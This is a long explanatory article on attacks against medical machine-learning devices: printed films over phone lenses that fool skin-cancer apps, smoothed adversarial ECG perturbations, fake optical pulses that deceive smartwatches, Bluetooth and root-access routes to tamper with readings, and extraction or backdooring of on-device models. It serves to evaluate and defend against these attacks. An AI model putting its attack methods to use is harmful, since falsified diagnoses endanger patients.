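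The scoring rules also affect the error rates. Oda and Takemoto tested each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, they counted an image as misread if a single answer was wrong. SkiniveMD's answers varied so much that they used its most frequent answer instead. The strict rule inflates error rates with and without the film, and can also inflate the difference between them. If every image had three trials and errors were independent, DermoApp's 33% and 83% would correspond to about 12.5% and 45% for a single photograph. Errors on the same image are unlikely to be independent, so the true rates for a user who takes one picture probably lie between these estimates and the reported figures, and the rise would still be large.

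Even without a film, these are poor results for a cancer test. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a July 2026 review, cites studies in which phone apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk, and it concludes that the evidence does not support using apps as standalone diagnostic tools. Dermatologists at a New York cancer hospital tested every melanoma app they could find and measured an average accuracy of 59%, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. Ordinary errors put every user at risk, not only those whose lens somebody has covered with a film.

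### Did the pattern matter?

The film might work because its pattern exploits what the model has learned, as an adversarial example does, or simply because its spots make the picture worse. Oda and Takemoto favour the first explanation, but several of their results fit the second at least as well.

Errors on benign moles barely changed. With the ResNet-18 film, DermoApp flagged 17 of 100 melanomas and 3 of 50 benign moles, compared with 67 and 4 before, so it answered "not melanoma" for 130 of the 150 lesions. A model might well do that when a picture loses the colours and edges that mark a melanoma, because benign moles are usually the most common class in its training data. They made up two-thirds of the images used for the surrogates.

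Oda and Takemoto concluded that benign moles resist the attack better, because they had seen the same tendency in the digital tests. In those tests, though, the patterns had mostly pushed images of every kind towards "vascular lesion", a class of benign marks formed by blood vessels. If DermoApp's model mistook a benign mole for a vascular lesion, the app would still answer "not melanoma", which would count as correct.

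Blemish Types has seven categories, so it should have revealed such a shift, but with the ResNet-18 film it misclassified none of the 17 benign moles it had first classified correctly. The digital version of the same pattern had made one surrogate, VGG-16, misclassify 86% of benign moles. In both Blemish Types and SkiniveMD, films sometimes corrected an earlier mistake by changing the answer to "benign mole". The printed films therefore seem to have affected the apps differently from how the digital patterns affected the surrogates.

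The ranking of the patterns is also hard to explain if their details caused the errors. The patterns computed on MobileNetV3 and ViT-Base-16 transferred poorly in the digital tests, with average success rates of about 44%, roughly half that of the ResNet-18 pattern. On DermoApp, they led to error rates of 73% and 86% on melanomas, while the full range across all eleven films was 70% to 86%. Across the eleven, the correlation between digital transfer and melanoma error rate is only 0.10 for DermoApp and 0.01 for Blemish Types, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

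SkiniveMD is the exception, with a correlation of 0.73. The two films computed on vision transformers left its overall melanoma error rate unchanged, so merely covering the lens with a spotted film was evidently not enough to raise it. But with 20 melanomas, the gap between those two films and the ResNet-18 film is only five images. The lack of correlation for the other apps is also inconclusive, because all eleven patterns came from an optimisation and perhaps even the weaker ones were strong enough for DermoApp.

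The physical experiment needed a film with a random pattern as a control, but the published results include none. The digital experiment had such a control, and random patterns gave error rates of 15% to 25%. Oda and Takemoto describe these as about the same as the models' ordinary error rates. That slightly understates the effect, because the random patterns raised the error rates of all eleven surrogates by two to eleven percentage points, with an average of six.

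A rise of six points is much smaller than a rise of 70, but it could still include many missed melanomas, because melanomas made up only 354 of the 3,015 test images. If random spots caused a model to miss an extra half of the melanomas and did nothing else, its overall error rate would rise by just under six points. The published figures don't break the random-pattern errors down by diagnosis, so they neither confirm nor rule out this possibility. The film did raise missed melanomas by about 50 points on DermoApp.

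In one preliminary test, Oda and Takemoto found that different transparent films gave similar success rates, from which they infer that the pattern matters more than the material. The rates would also be similar if any spotted film worked. Random degradation can hurt skin classifiers. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) cut accuracy by up to 23.75% using random noise, some of it confined to particular parts of the picture.

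A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations by testing each app on the same melanomas through a plain film, the computed pattern, and a film with the same spots in random positions. Bortsova and colleagues ran the equivalent test for digital attacks by shuffling their pixel changes. If DermoApp also missed about 80% of melanomas with the rearranged spots, the computed pattern would be irrelevant. If it missed about a third, as it did with a bare lens, the pattern would account for nearly all the additional misses.

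Another way to distinguish an attack from the effect of a poor picture is to aim for a particular wrong answer. Li and colleagues pointed out that many harmless changes, such as rotating or cropping a picture, can make a classifier err, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of an attack. Blur would hardly ever make a classifier label a keyboard as a mouse in more than half the frames of a video. Oda and Takemoto did not aim for a chosen answer because the three apps use different sets of diagnoses. With DermoApp, they could have tried a film designed to make the app classify benign moles as melanomas, since a poor picture seems unlikely to cause that error.

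Research on car cameras shows how much such a test can add. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) computed small scratches that catch the light of headlamps and mislead software that estimates distances. In simulated night scenes, one model placed vehicles 32% closer or 23% farther away, depending on which error the scratches were designed to cause. Random scratches shifted its estimates by an average of 3%, so ordinary damage would not push them strongly in whichever direction the attacker chose. On real cameras, the team also compared two unscratched covers with each other, and found that a scratched cover shifted the estimates by less than 2% on average when the car's lights were off.

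A pattern on a lens can exploit a model when the attacker has computed it on that model or can query one like it. The skin app study has not yet shown that this happened to apps whose models the attacker had never seen. The sticker may have worked simply by making the picture worse, which would fit the report by Flinn (2025), in *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds*, that "something as simple as a transparent sticker" could fool the apps. Which explanation is right makes no difference to a patient whose melanoma the app misses, but it matters to the developer. If a poor picture is enough, a greasy or scratched lens could have the same effect with no attacker involved, and training the model on bad photographs might help more than defending it against adversarial examples.

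### Tablets, a monitor and no skin

To avoid the ethical problems of testing on people, Oda and Takemoto displayed the ISIC images on a computer monitor and photographed them with an Android tablet, or with an iPad for SkiniveMD. A mount held the camera at a fixed distance, directly facing the screen, and the lighting was kept constant.

Photographing a screen may have made the apps easier to fool. Without a film, DermoApp was right on 75.3% of the images, compared with the 96.8% its developer reports, and SkiniveMD was right on 57.5%, compared with about 90%. (Blemish Types did better than its developer's figure, 85.0% against 70.5%.) Oda and Takemoto caution against drawing strong conclusions from these gaps, since both the images and the way they were captured differed from the developers' tests. But if the screen had already brought many melanomas close to the threshold, a small further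 change would be enough to push them across it, so the film might have less effect on real skin.

The fixed mount also made it easier for the film to work. When someone holds the phone, the distance, tilt and light all vary, and the light changes the colours of the spots. Li and colleagues' films still worked when the angle and distance changed, but their team could inspect the model. SkiniveMD requires dermoscopic images to assess cancer risk. Clinicians normally take these through a magnifying attachment, and nobody tested a film underneath one.

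The choice of images also helped the attacker. ISIC 2018 is a standard public collection, and the apps' developers may also have trained on it, which would have helped the patterns transfer.

There is little evidence that people would overlook the film. The team uses the phrase "visual imperceptibility" in the abstract, and the published example pictures show only slight shifts in colour. But the team took those pictures separately, because most of the apps don't let users save what the camera captures, and they report no test in which viewers tried to tell the pictures apart.

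The paper acknowledges some of these problems. It calls for tests on real lesions, in varied light, from varied angles and on a wider range of patients, and it says the researchers could not test any defence because they had no access to the apps' code. It does not list the missing random-pattern film as a limitation.

### Who would put a film on a lens?

Patients who want to avoid paying for a specialist can simply not make an appointment, so Oda and Takemoto's suggestion that poorer patients might manipulate an app for this purpose is hard to believe. Even if somebody else relied on the app's answer, photographing a different mole would be easier than training a surrogate model.

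A film makes more sense for an attacker who can handle the device but won't be there when someone takes the picture, because once in place it affects every later photograph. A relative with a grudge would fit, and the paper mentions revenge. A tablet that several nurses share would be a more damaging target than a private phone, since one film could affect the diagnosis of every patient examined with it.

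The paper also mentions insurance fraud, sabotage of a rival developer's app, and attempts to undermine trust in medical AI. It describes attackers who flood health services with false alarms, but its films were poorly suited to that. The ResNet-18 film did not increase false alarms on any of the apps, and the highest rate any film produced on DermoApp was 26%, up from 8%. The demonstrated harm is false reassurance, and it is difficult to name anyone who would profit from falsely reassuring strangers.

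Researchers disagree about how easily someone would discover the film. Oda and Takemoto expect it to pass for one of the protective films that many people put on their phone lenses. He and colleagues argue that anyone who finds a printed sticker during a routine inspection would recognize the attack, because the sticker has no innocent explanation. Their argument is stronger for car cameras, which rarely carry protective films, than for phones. Phone owners might still notice the film, because they wipe their lenses and protective films don't normally have spots. If the attacker removes the film in time, an investigator might have neither the film nor the photograph, because DermoApp does not need to store images.

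### Checks when the picture is taken

The easiest precaution is for the app to tell users to remove anything covering the lens and wipe it before each photograph. This takes a few seconds and, if users complied, would remove a film that somebody else had put there, but it would not stop users who applied the film themselves. It would also help with grease and dust.

Oda and Takemoto propose asking for photographs from several angles and checking that the app's answers agree. But a film on the camera moves with it, so the spots stay in the same part of every frame. If the pattern works from all angles, the app will be consistently wrong. Li and colleagues' model named the object correctly in only 19% to 33% of the frames across five videos shot from many viewpoints. Checking for disagreement might catch a film that works only some of the time, but the fixed-mount experiment doesn't show how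 often that would happen.

Such a check would also raise many false alarms. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested models that matched dermatologists at telling melanomas from benign moles. One model gave conflicting answers for 24 of 79 lesions when shown different pictures of the same lesion from the same clinic visit. Rotating or flipping a single picture, or adjusting its brightness and contrast, led to errors on 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the image collection. An app that referred people to a doctor whenever its answers conflicted could refer nearly a third of its honest users for that reason alone.

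A less strict rule would require fewer repeat photographs. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, a model sorted phone pictures of the cervix into normal, indeterminate and precancerous. Two pictures from the same visit received the same result 79% of the time, but only about 2.5% of the pairs had one picture rated normal and the other precancerous. A skin app could compare the underlying scores and ask for another photograph only when they were far apart. This rule would miss films that shifted the score by a moderate amount, which is enough to change the result for moles close to the threshold.

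Many phones have more than one rear camera, so an app could take one picture through each. A film over a single lens would then affect only one picture. A similar setup did badly when He and colleagues scratched one lens of a stereo camera and left the other clean. The system estimated that a surface 21 metres away was two metres away. But a stereo system combines both views into one estimate, whereas a skin app could classify each picture separately and compare the results. This would cause the same false alarms as using several angles, and probably more, because the lenses differ.

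Image-quality checks reject pictures that are blurred, dark or badly framed. A check would have to be strict to stop a faint film, and the apps already reject many pictures. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review of nine studies, found high rates of images that the apps could not evaluate, even though clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the photographs. People at home would probably do worse. If an app keeps rejecting her photographs, someone with a melanoma may give up, and the check would then do as much harm as the film.

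Repairing the picture with software is no safer. He and colleagues tried removing the streaks from their scratches, which reduced the errors but risked deleting real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the attack stronger. Adversarial training failed as soon as they used an adaptive attack, computing new scratches against the retrained model. The benefit of adversarial training for skin cancer classifiers also varies greatly with network design, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. Oda and Takemoto expect films to be especially hard to defend against with this training, because wide, soft blurs resemble ordinary variation in light and colour.

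He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optics. On a phone, the app could ask the user to photograph a blank sheet of paper before the mole. Any spots on the film would show up against the white and stay in the same place in the image when the user moved the phone. This would take one extra photograph and no new hardware, though developers would have to find out how often dust, scratches and uneven light cause false alarms. A user could still cheat by photographing the paper before putting on the film.

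## Heart tracings and other signals from wearable and home devices

A heart monitor may record all day, and few wearers could tell a healthy tracing from a dangerous one. Users of a skin app, by contrast, choose when to take a photograph and can see roughly what the model receives. An attacker can slightly distort the signal from a real heartbeat so that the model misclassifies it, or give the sensor a fake heartbeat, which the model classifies correctly. Research on heart-rhythm models began with distortion, but fake heartbeats have worked better on real devices, and a defence against one attack often does nothing against the other.

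### From a voltage to a rhythm label

The heart's electrical activity produces a signal of about one millivolt at the skin, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) plots that voltage over time. In a healthy beat, a small bump called the P wave appears as the upper chambers activate. A sharp spike called the QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate, and then a broader bump called the T wave appears as they recover. A full hospital ECG combines twelve views of the heart, called leads, whereas a watch or patch usually records one.

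The device amplifies the voltage, filters out drift and mains hum, and measures the remaining signal several hundred times a second. At 300 measurements a second, a 30-second recording is a list of 9,000 numbers. Some systems find the spikes, cut the list into single beats and label each one, for example as normal or premature. Others give the whole recording one label. The most important label for consumer devices is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. Its main signs are uneven gaps between the spikes and missing P waves.

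Many watches also measure the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). The watch shines green light into the skin, and a sensor measures how much comes back. That amount changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. PPG gives the timing of the beats but not the heart's electrical waves.

### Why image attacks leave square edges

The attack on the mole photograph moved every pixel up or down by the full ε. On a heart tracing, the same method adds a visible square wave that no heart produces. Neighbouring measurements that move in the same direction form a plateau, and where the direction changes, the line jumps by 2ε from one measurement to the next.

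Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found a way round this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. Their altered tracing has the form

x′ = x + S(θ)

where x is the original tracing, θ is a list of changes no larger than ε, and S replaces each change with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With a plain three-point average, the changes +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 have +⅓ and −⅓ in the middle, so the cliff becomes a slope. An average of changes within the limit also stays within the limit.

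Smoothing a finished attack might ruin it. The team instead used white-box access to search for the θ that would fool the network after smoothing. The weighted-sum model shows what the smoothing costs an attacker. Smoothing the changes affects the score exactly as smoothing the weights would, so the largest possible shift falls to

ε × (|S(w)₁| + |S(w)₂| + … + |S(w)ₙ|)

A three-point average cuts the attack's force by two-thirds if the weights alternate between 0.001 and −0.001, but by very little if neighbouring weights mostly share a sign. As with the film on the camera lens, the attacker can exploit only features that extend over many neighbouring values. Han and colleagues found that the network still had plenty of such features.

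### What the 74% counts

The team used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between nine seconds and about a minute long. Of these, 5,076 were normal, 758 showed atrial fibrillation, 2,415 showed another rhythm and 279 were mostly noise. The team attacked a 13-layer network that had won the competition. They trained it on 90% of the recordings, and it was 88% accurate on the rest.

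The attack changed the labels of 74% of the test tracings that the network had originally classified correctly. If the labels that were already wrong stayed wrong, the network's accuracy on the whole test set fell from 88% to about 23%.

The 74% figure covers all four classes, but Medical Xpress (2020) reported it as the rate at which the system mistook normal tracings for atrial fibrillation. The attack was designed to make the network label atrial fibrillation as "normal" and give the other classes any wrong label. Missing atrial fibrillation is the error most likely to hurt someone, but the 74% alone doesn't show how often that happened. Fewer than one recording in eleven showed atrial fibrillation, so the network could have missed all of those cases or none of them.

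Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical system, then compared 250 original tracings with their altered versions. On average, they judged both tracings to be in the same class in 246.5 pairs. In the other 1.4%, the alteration seemed to change the diagnosis. Medical Xpress presented this 1.4% as the clinicians' counterpart to the 74%, but it is not a rate of clinical misdiagnosis. The paper also concludes that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the altered signals, which follows only if the network had already misclassified all 250.

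In a second test, the clinicians tried to pick out the altered tracing in each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time with the square-edged attack and 62% with the smoothed one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020), the senior author, Lior Jankelson, said that a human reviewer would see no difference. The 62% result suggests that experts can sometimes see one, at least with the original beside it, though a doctor reading a patient's ECG would have only one version. An independent study, *ECGadv* (2019) by Chen and colleagues, supports the more important finding, as cardiologists who labelled a shuffled set of 48 original and altered tracings gave every altered one the same label as its original.

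Han and colleagues also tested whether their altered tracings would still fool the network after random noise was added. They added noise to one altered tracing 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and all 1,000 versions fooled the network. Across the test set, the attack still worked after such noise in 87.6% of the cases where it had originally succeeded. This suggests that an attack could work even if the signal were delivered somewhat inaccurately, but all of these tests were run on a computer.

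### Who can reach the signal

An attacker has to change the signal somewhere between the skin and the model. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers acknowledged that this would require direct access, which a hacker is unlikely to have. That is mostly true of a stranger attacking over the internet.

Malicious software on the phone would be the most convenient way to tamper with recordings, since many portable monitors send them there. But phone systems keep one app's files away from another's, so the software would need root access, meaning complete control of the phone. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, consider this impractical on mainstream products such as the Apple Watch. Akinbi and Raj (2025), in *A systematic security analysis of medical internet of things (MIoT) ecosystems*, gained root access to an Android phone paired with three portable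 ECG monitors. Two of the monitors' apps ran normally, and the third ran after the researchers hid the root access from it. They could then read stored tracings and results. They did not alter any, though software with root access probably could. An owner who wants to cheat can also gain root access to her own phone.

Attackers may also be able to alter readings sent over Bluetooth from a home monitor to a phone. Akinbi and Raj found that the Beurer BM 95 sent heart and blood pressure readings unencrypted. The KardiaMobile 6L and the Omron Complete encrypted theirs, but both paired with the phone without authentication, so neither device confirmed the other's identity. Encryption then keeps out an attacker who arrives after pairing, but it may not stop one who is nearby during pairing and poses as the monitor to the phone and as the phone to the monitor. Akinbi and Raj describe injecting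 false readings this way as possible but do not demonstrate it. An intruder in a home hub or clinic server that relays the readings would be in a similar position without having to be near the patient.

A wearer can falsify her own reading by strapping the watch to someone else or, with more effort, by adding a signal at the electrode. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tried the second approach on a healthy volunteer. They designed a short disturbance to make any heartbeat look premature, and fed it by wire into the live signal before the target device digitised that signal. The disturbance had to survive the filter, work wherever it landed within a beat, and stay small enough that the software did not count it as an extra beat.

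In simulation, the attack produced the intended label for 65.4% of beats when imitating premature beats from the upper chambers, and 56.2% when imitating those from the lower chambers. On the volunteer, 40 injections over two minutes produced only about five extra false upper-chamber beats, or three lower-chamber ones. The classifier already mislabelled 7.8% of the volunteer's beats with nothing injected, so five more would be hard to notice. Although the team had full knowledge of the classifier, most of the attack failed because of hardware noise and poor timing. They also conceded that a specialist looking at the tracing would become suspicious. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* describes attacks that don't need inside knowledge of an ECG model, but attacking real hardware without that knowledge would presumably succeed even less often.

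Ono and colleagues concluded that hospital staff were the most likely attackers, because they handle the device and might know the model. They also suggested that patients might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid paying for treatment, but this motive is no more convincing here than it was for skin apps. A driver who would lose their licence over a heart condition has a stronger reason to hide it.

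### Interference and fake pulses

An attacker might also disturb the sensor without touching it, because a wire can pick up radio signals like an antenna. In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues transmitted false heart signals at low power towards implantable heart devices. They stopped a pacemaker from pacing and made a defibrillator deliver shocks from one to two metres away when the devices and their leads were in open air. The range fell to less than five centimetres when they immersed the equipment in salt water to imitate the body.

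The same team connected an external ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. Interference made the machine show a steady pulse of 66 beats a minute. However, the reading took one to two minutes to settle, and the researchers had left two leads unattached within five centimetres of the antenna. The machine's filters blocked higher radio frequencies, which are easier to transmit. Filters cannot remove a false signal at the heart's own frequencies without also removing the heartbeat, but sending such low frequencies takes much more power. These experiments tested monitors and implants, not diagnostic models, and at these ranges the attacker would have to be almost touching the patient.

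Optical sensors have proved easier to deceive. Wang and colleagues placed a small liquid-crystal panel in front of the sensor and varied how much light it returned, as blood in the skin would. Their own atrial fibrillation detector, which used 68 measures of the timing between beats, classified the fake signals as the intended condition in 96.7% of trials. When they imitated a particular person's pulse, more than half of the attempts worked only if the panel was within one to five centimetres, depending on the sensor.

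The team then tested commercial products, including Apple and Huawei watches, a Samsung phone and a medical pulse oximeter. They counted a product as compromised if at least one of five attempts worked, and every product met that lenient standard. The overall success rates were 90% for heart rate and 80% for rhythm functions. The Huawei watch stored both a false warning of atrial fibrillation and a false healthy result. Most of the unsuccessful attempts failed because a watch detected that nobody seemed to be wearing it.

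The software interprets the fake pulse correctly, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A more accurate or more robust model would accept the pulse just as readily. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the model, which explains much of why the result differs from the one on Ono's volunteer. Wang and colleagues suggest several people who might use a fake pulse: a suspect who wants a heart-rate record as an alibi, a claimant in an injury case, a clinic that wants to sell further tests, or a relative who hides symptoms while the patient sleeps. The suspect and the claimant own the watch and can try as often as they like.

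### The Contec patient monitors

On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the Contec CMS8000, a widely used Chinese-made vital-signs monitor for hospitals and homes, contained a backdoor that would have allowed remote access. The monitor's built-in software tried to contact a fixed internet address that belonged to a university, with no apparent connection to the patient's care. The monitor could download files from that address and overwrite its own programs with them without checking them, and it also sent patient data there. The FDA advised users who relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and find an alternative. It said it knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths.

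Within days, the security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor". Its researchers found the same address in the manual, where the manufacturer told hospitals to assign it to the central station that collects readings from the bedside monitors. If a hospital did this, the traffic would stay on its internal network. If not, the monitor would try to connect to its station over the public internet and might reach a stranger's computer. Claroty therefore thought insecure design was more likely than a deliberate backdoor.

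The manual lists the address, which is good evidence against a secret plan because someone hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to publish it. The risk to a patient at home is much the same either way, since the monitor would still accept new programs from any computer that responded at that address. Such a program could in principle change the readings before they reached a nurse or a model. Neither CISA nor Claroty reported that anyone had done this, and nobody showed that the flaw had fooled a diagnostic model.

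### When the readings never stop

Continuous monitoring gives an attacker many chances to cause a false alarm but makes it harder to hide an illness. Suppose a monitor judges a recording in separate windows, and an attack has an independent 10% chance of fooling it in each one. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 windows is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To hide an abnormal rhythm that lasts for 20 windows, the attacker has to succeed in all 20. Even at the 74% success rate that Han and colleagues achieved, the chance would be 0.74²⁰, or about 0.2%. An attack that works once on a particular heart will probably keep working, though, so hiding a rhythm would be easier than this calculation suggests.

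A monitor that waits for three abnormal windows in a row would raise far fewer false alarms, since the chance of a false alarm from any given three windows falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand. It would also warn later when the danger is real. That delay may be reasonable before a watch suggests a visit to a doctor, but not before it reports a cardiac arrest.

A single reading can do more harm if it sets a dose. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of d-Nav, an app that uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. It takes glucose readings from a linked meter or from numbers the patient types in. A falsely high reading could lead to too much insulin and dangerously low blood sugar, and a false number can be typed in without any technical attack. The fully automatic insulin systems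 on the market at the time did not use machine learning, although the team expected them to adopt it soon. These systems increasingly let patients combine a sensor, a controller and a pump from different companies, so the controller may have to rely on a sensor made by another company.

Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 machine-learning devices they analysed were susceptible to false data injection, with consequences ranging from lost vision to death. They reached that figure by matching each device with published attacks on its type of model and with known weaknesses in the phones, meters, cameras or scanners that supply its data, not by breaking into the 11 devices. For nearly half the devices, they had to guess the type of model. The list can help engineers decide where to look, but it does not show how often an attack would work or whether a device's dose limits would contain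 the damage.

The team also cites an analysis of problem reports sent to the FDA about machine-learning devices. More than 80% of the reports involved missing or wrongly captured data. Loose electrodes and failed sensors presumably cause most such problems. These ordinary faults can also hide an attack, because a manufacturer that receives a complaint about one absurd glucose reading has good reason to blame the sensor.

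### Checking the signal and its source

*Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), a paper on identifying wearers by their pulse, proposes checking a watch's optical signal against its motion sensor, because each real beat moves the wrist very slightly. It also suggests changing the colour or brightness of the light at random, so that a forger cannot prepare the right response in advance. The paper considered a convincing fake far beyond ordinary attackers, but in the same month Wang and colleagues described a device, built from cheap parts, that could produce one. Changing colours would exploit a weakness of that device, which cannot control its response to several colours separately. The motion check may be less reliable when the wearer is walking, and its usefulness depends on how many genuine pulses it rejects.

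Implants can check whether a signal comes from living tissue. Heart muscle cannot respond again immediately after it has contracted, so Foo Kune and colleagues proposed that an implant send a small pulse and look for reactions that real muscle could not produce. They also tested shielding and filtering, which weakened the interference but did not eliminate it.

A simple program can check the model's answer on a distorted tracing against the spacing of the beats. A small, smooth change can alter subtle features of the waves but can't easily move the tall spikes, so the program could still detect irregular gaps. Han and colleagues recommend using such coarse features, and Jankelson suggested combining networks with traditional classifiers. The fake pulse would pass the spacing check because Wang and colleagues chose its gaps to match the condition they wanted.

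Authenticated links protect the signal after it leaves the sensor. Akinbi and Raj recommend pairing methods in which the monitor and phone confirm each other's identity, for example by comparing a number or exchanging a key outside Bluetooth. They note that older monitors can't switch to newer Bluetooth versions because of hardware limits. Han and colleagues go further, calling for a verifiable record from the device to the final analysis. Both measures would stop someone from replacing a recording in transit, but like a hash computed in a camera, they would also certify a fake pulse presented to the sensor as genuine.

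### Several models instead of one

Another defence is to average the outputs of a group of networks, called an ensemble. This helps little if an attack on one network also works on the others. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, therefore trained the networks in each ensemble to rely on different features. They tested the ensembles on the same 2017 recordings with the smoothed attack, which they adapted to target every network at once. Strength 10 is the level that Han and colleagues used.

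| Share of tracings classified correctly | No attack | Strength 10 | Strength 50 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained to use different features | 84.4% | 68.5% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 17.2% |
| Both methods | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 29.0% |

At strength 10, even the ordinary ensemble did much better than the single network. Wiedeman and Wang compare its error rate of 33.18% with the earlier 74%, but the 33.18% includes tracings that the ensemble got wrong before any attack, and it matches their result for the square-edged attack, not the smoothed one. The 74% is the share of the single network's correct answers that the smoothed attack changed. For the ensemble, that share was about 18%, so the advantage is larger than they say. Differences in how the two teams trained their networks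 and ran the attack may explain part of it.

The advantage disappears against stronger attacks, where adversarial training matters more than variety. On a second collection, of 12-lead ECGs with nine diagnoses, adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered tracings from 80.3% to 58.4%. That loss is too large to recommend the method, because it would make diagnosis less reliable for every patient in order to protect against a rare attacker.

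An ensemble can still be useful when it is wrong if its members disagree, because the disagreement can be used to flag the result as uncertain. Wiedeman and Wang built an ensemble whose networks were trained on different features and given different frequency ranges. At strength 50 on the single-lead recordings, it classified only 3.9% of tracings correctly, but it flagged 67% of its errors as uncertain, averaged over all possible cut-offs, compared with 17% for the ordinary ensemble. A monitoring service could send the flagged tracings to a clinician.

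Jankelson wanted an expert to review every ECG used for a medical decision, though his own paper called it impractical for clinicians to read as many ECGs as consumer devices produce. Reviewing only the uncertain tracings is a workable compromise for distorted signals, which the clinicians in both early studies nearly always read correctly. It would not help with a convincing fake pulse recording, because nothing in it would make the models' results differ, and a cardiologist who reviewed it would see what appeared to be a real patient's pulse.

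## Models stored on the phone and retrained on users' data

A developer can average several networks, limit repeated submissions or refer doubtful results to a clinician only if they control the computer that runs the model, but many apps run it on the user's phone. Suppose two companies sell the same mole checker. One puts the model inside the app, as DermoApp's developer does, and the other keeps it on a server and has the app upload each photograph.

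If an app that checks skin photographs runs its model on the phone, users don't have to send anyone pictures of their skin, and the app works without a signal. In *Medicine on the Edge*, Nissen, Zagar and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for running medical language models on phones. But the company can't see whether someone is submitting the same picture hundreds of times with slight changes. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log submissions, slow them down and replace the model overnight. However, its users have to send their photographs over the internet, and Help Net Security's *The diagnosis is in* reports that many Android health apps transmit data without encryption.

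A server gives the company control only if outsiders can't bypass the app. An attacker who can reach the model directly can ignore a limit enforced only in the app, such as ten photographs a day. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* describes a test of 444 iPhone apps that use language models, in which 64% exposed credentials or other means of access that the researchers could exploit. Of these, 92 let anyone use the server without logging in. Health and fitness apps had the highest exposure rate of the categories examined.

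### What the file gives away

A model file contains the network's design and every weight, which a white-box attack requires and which would be hidden on a server. Every phone with the same version of the app holds the same weights, so an image that fools the attacker's copy should fool the others if they prepare it the same way. The attacker can also practise offline without the company noticing.

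Until recently, researchers mostly attacked models stored on phones through surrogate models, because the file formats that phones use let software run a model but not compute its gradients. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes the gradients computable again, which worked on 92.6% of 244 models from Android apps. Attacks on the restored models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks through surrogates, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller.

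Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, that having the model doesn't give an attacker control of anyone else's input. A stranger can study a mole-checking app's model and still have no way to alter another user's photograph. Users have both the model and the camera, so storing the model on the phone helps those who want to deceive their own app far more than it helps strangers. It could also help someone attack a server if the company ships a smaller version of its server model for offline use, because the smaller model would be a good surrogate.

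An attacker can also tamper with a copy of an app's model and persuade people to install the altered app. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, retrained models from real apps to behave normally unless an image contained a hidden trigger. The attack works only if the victim runs the altered app, so the risk is smaller for people who install apps only from official stores.

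### How many apps leave their models open

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored the models without encryption. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps that ran models on the phone encrypted them. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

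Few of these apps were medical, as only 50 of the 2,882 health apps ran a model on the phone. Sun and colleagues break down encryption by store and software framework, not by type of app. The models they recovered from encrypted apps mostly dealt with faces, identity cards, bank cards and malware.

Leaving a model unprotected matters less if the model was already public. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 Android apps and found 267 models in 101 of them. Of these, 182 were identical copies from a public Google toolkit. They compared the other 85 with TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library of pretrained models. In their results section, they report that 43 of the 85 (50.59%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model, but they give the share as 61.18% in the introduction and conclusion. Nearly half of the 43 came from MobileNet,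 a family of small networks that Google designed for phones.

Newer papers have done little to update these counts. *NeuroDeX* (2025) still cites the 41% figure. *THEMIS* (2025) reports 1,345 unencrypted models in 403 apps and only 21 encrypted ones, but the collection is probably not new, since *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) had already found 1,345 models in 394 apps. These figures may overstate developers' neglect, because 1,120 of the models in the 2022 count came from Google's toolkit, leaving 225 that a developer might have had a reason to protect.

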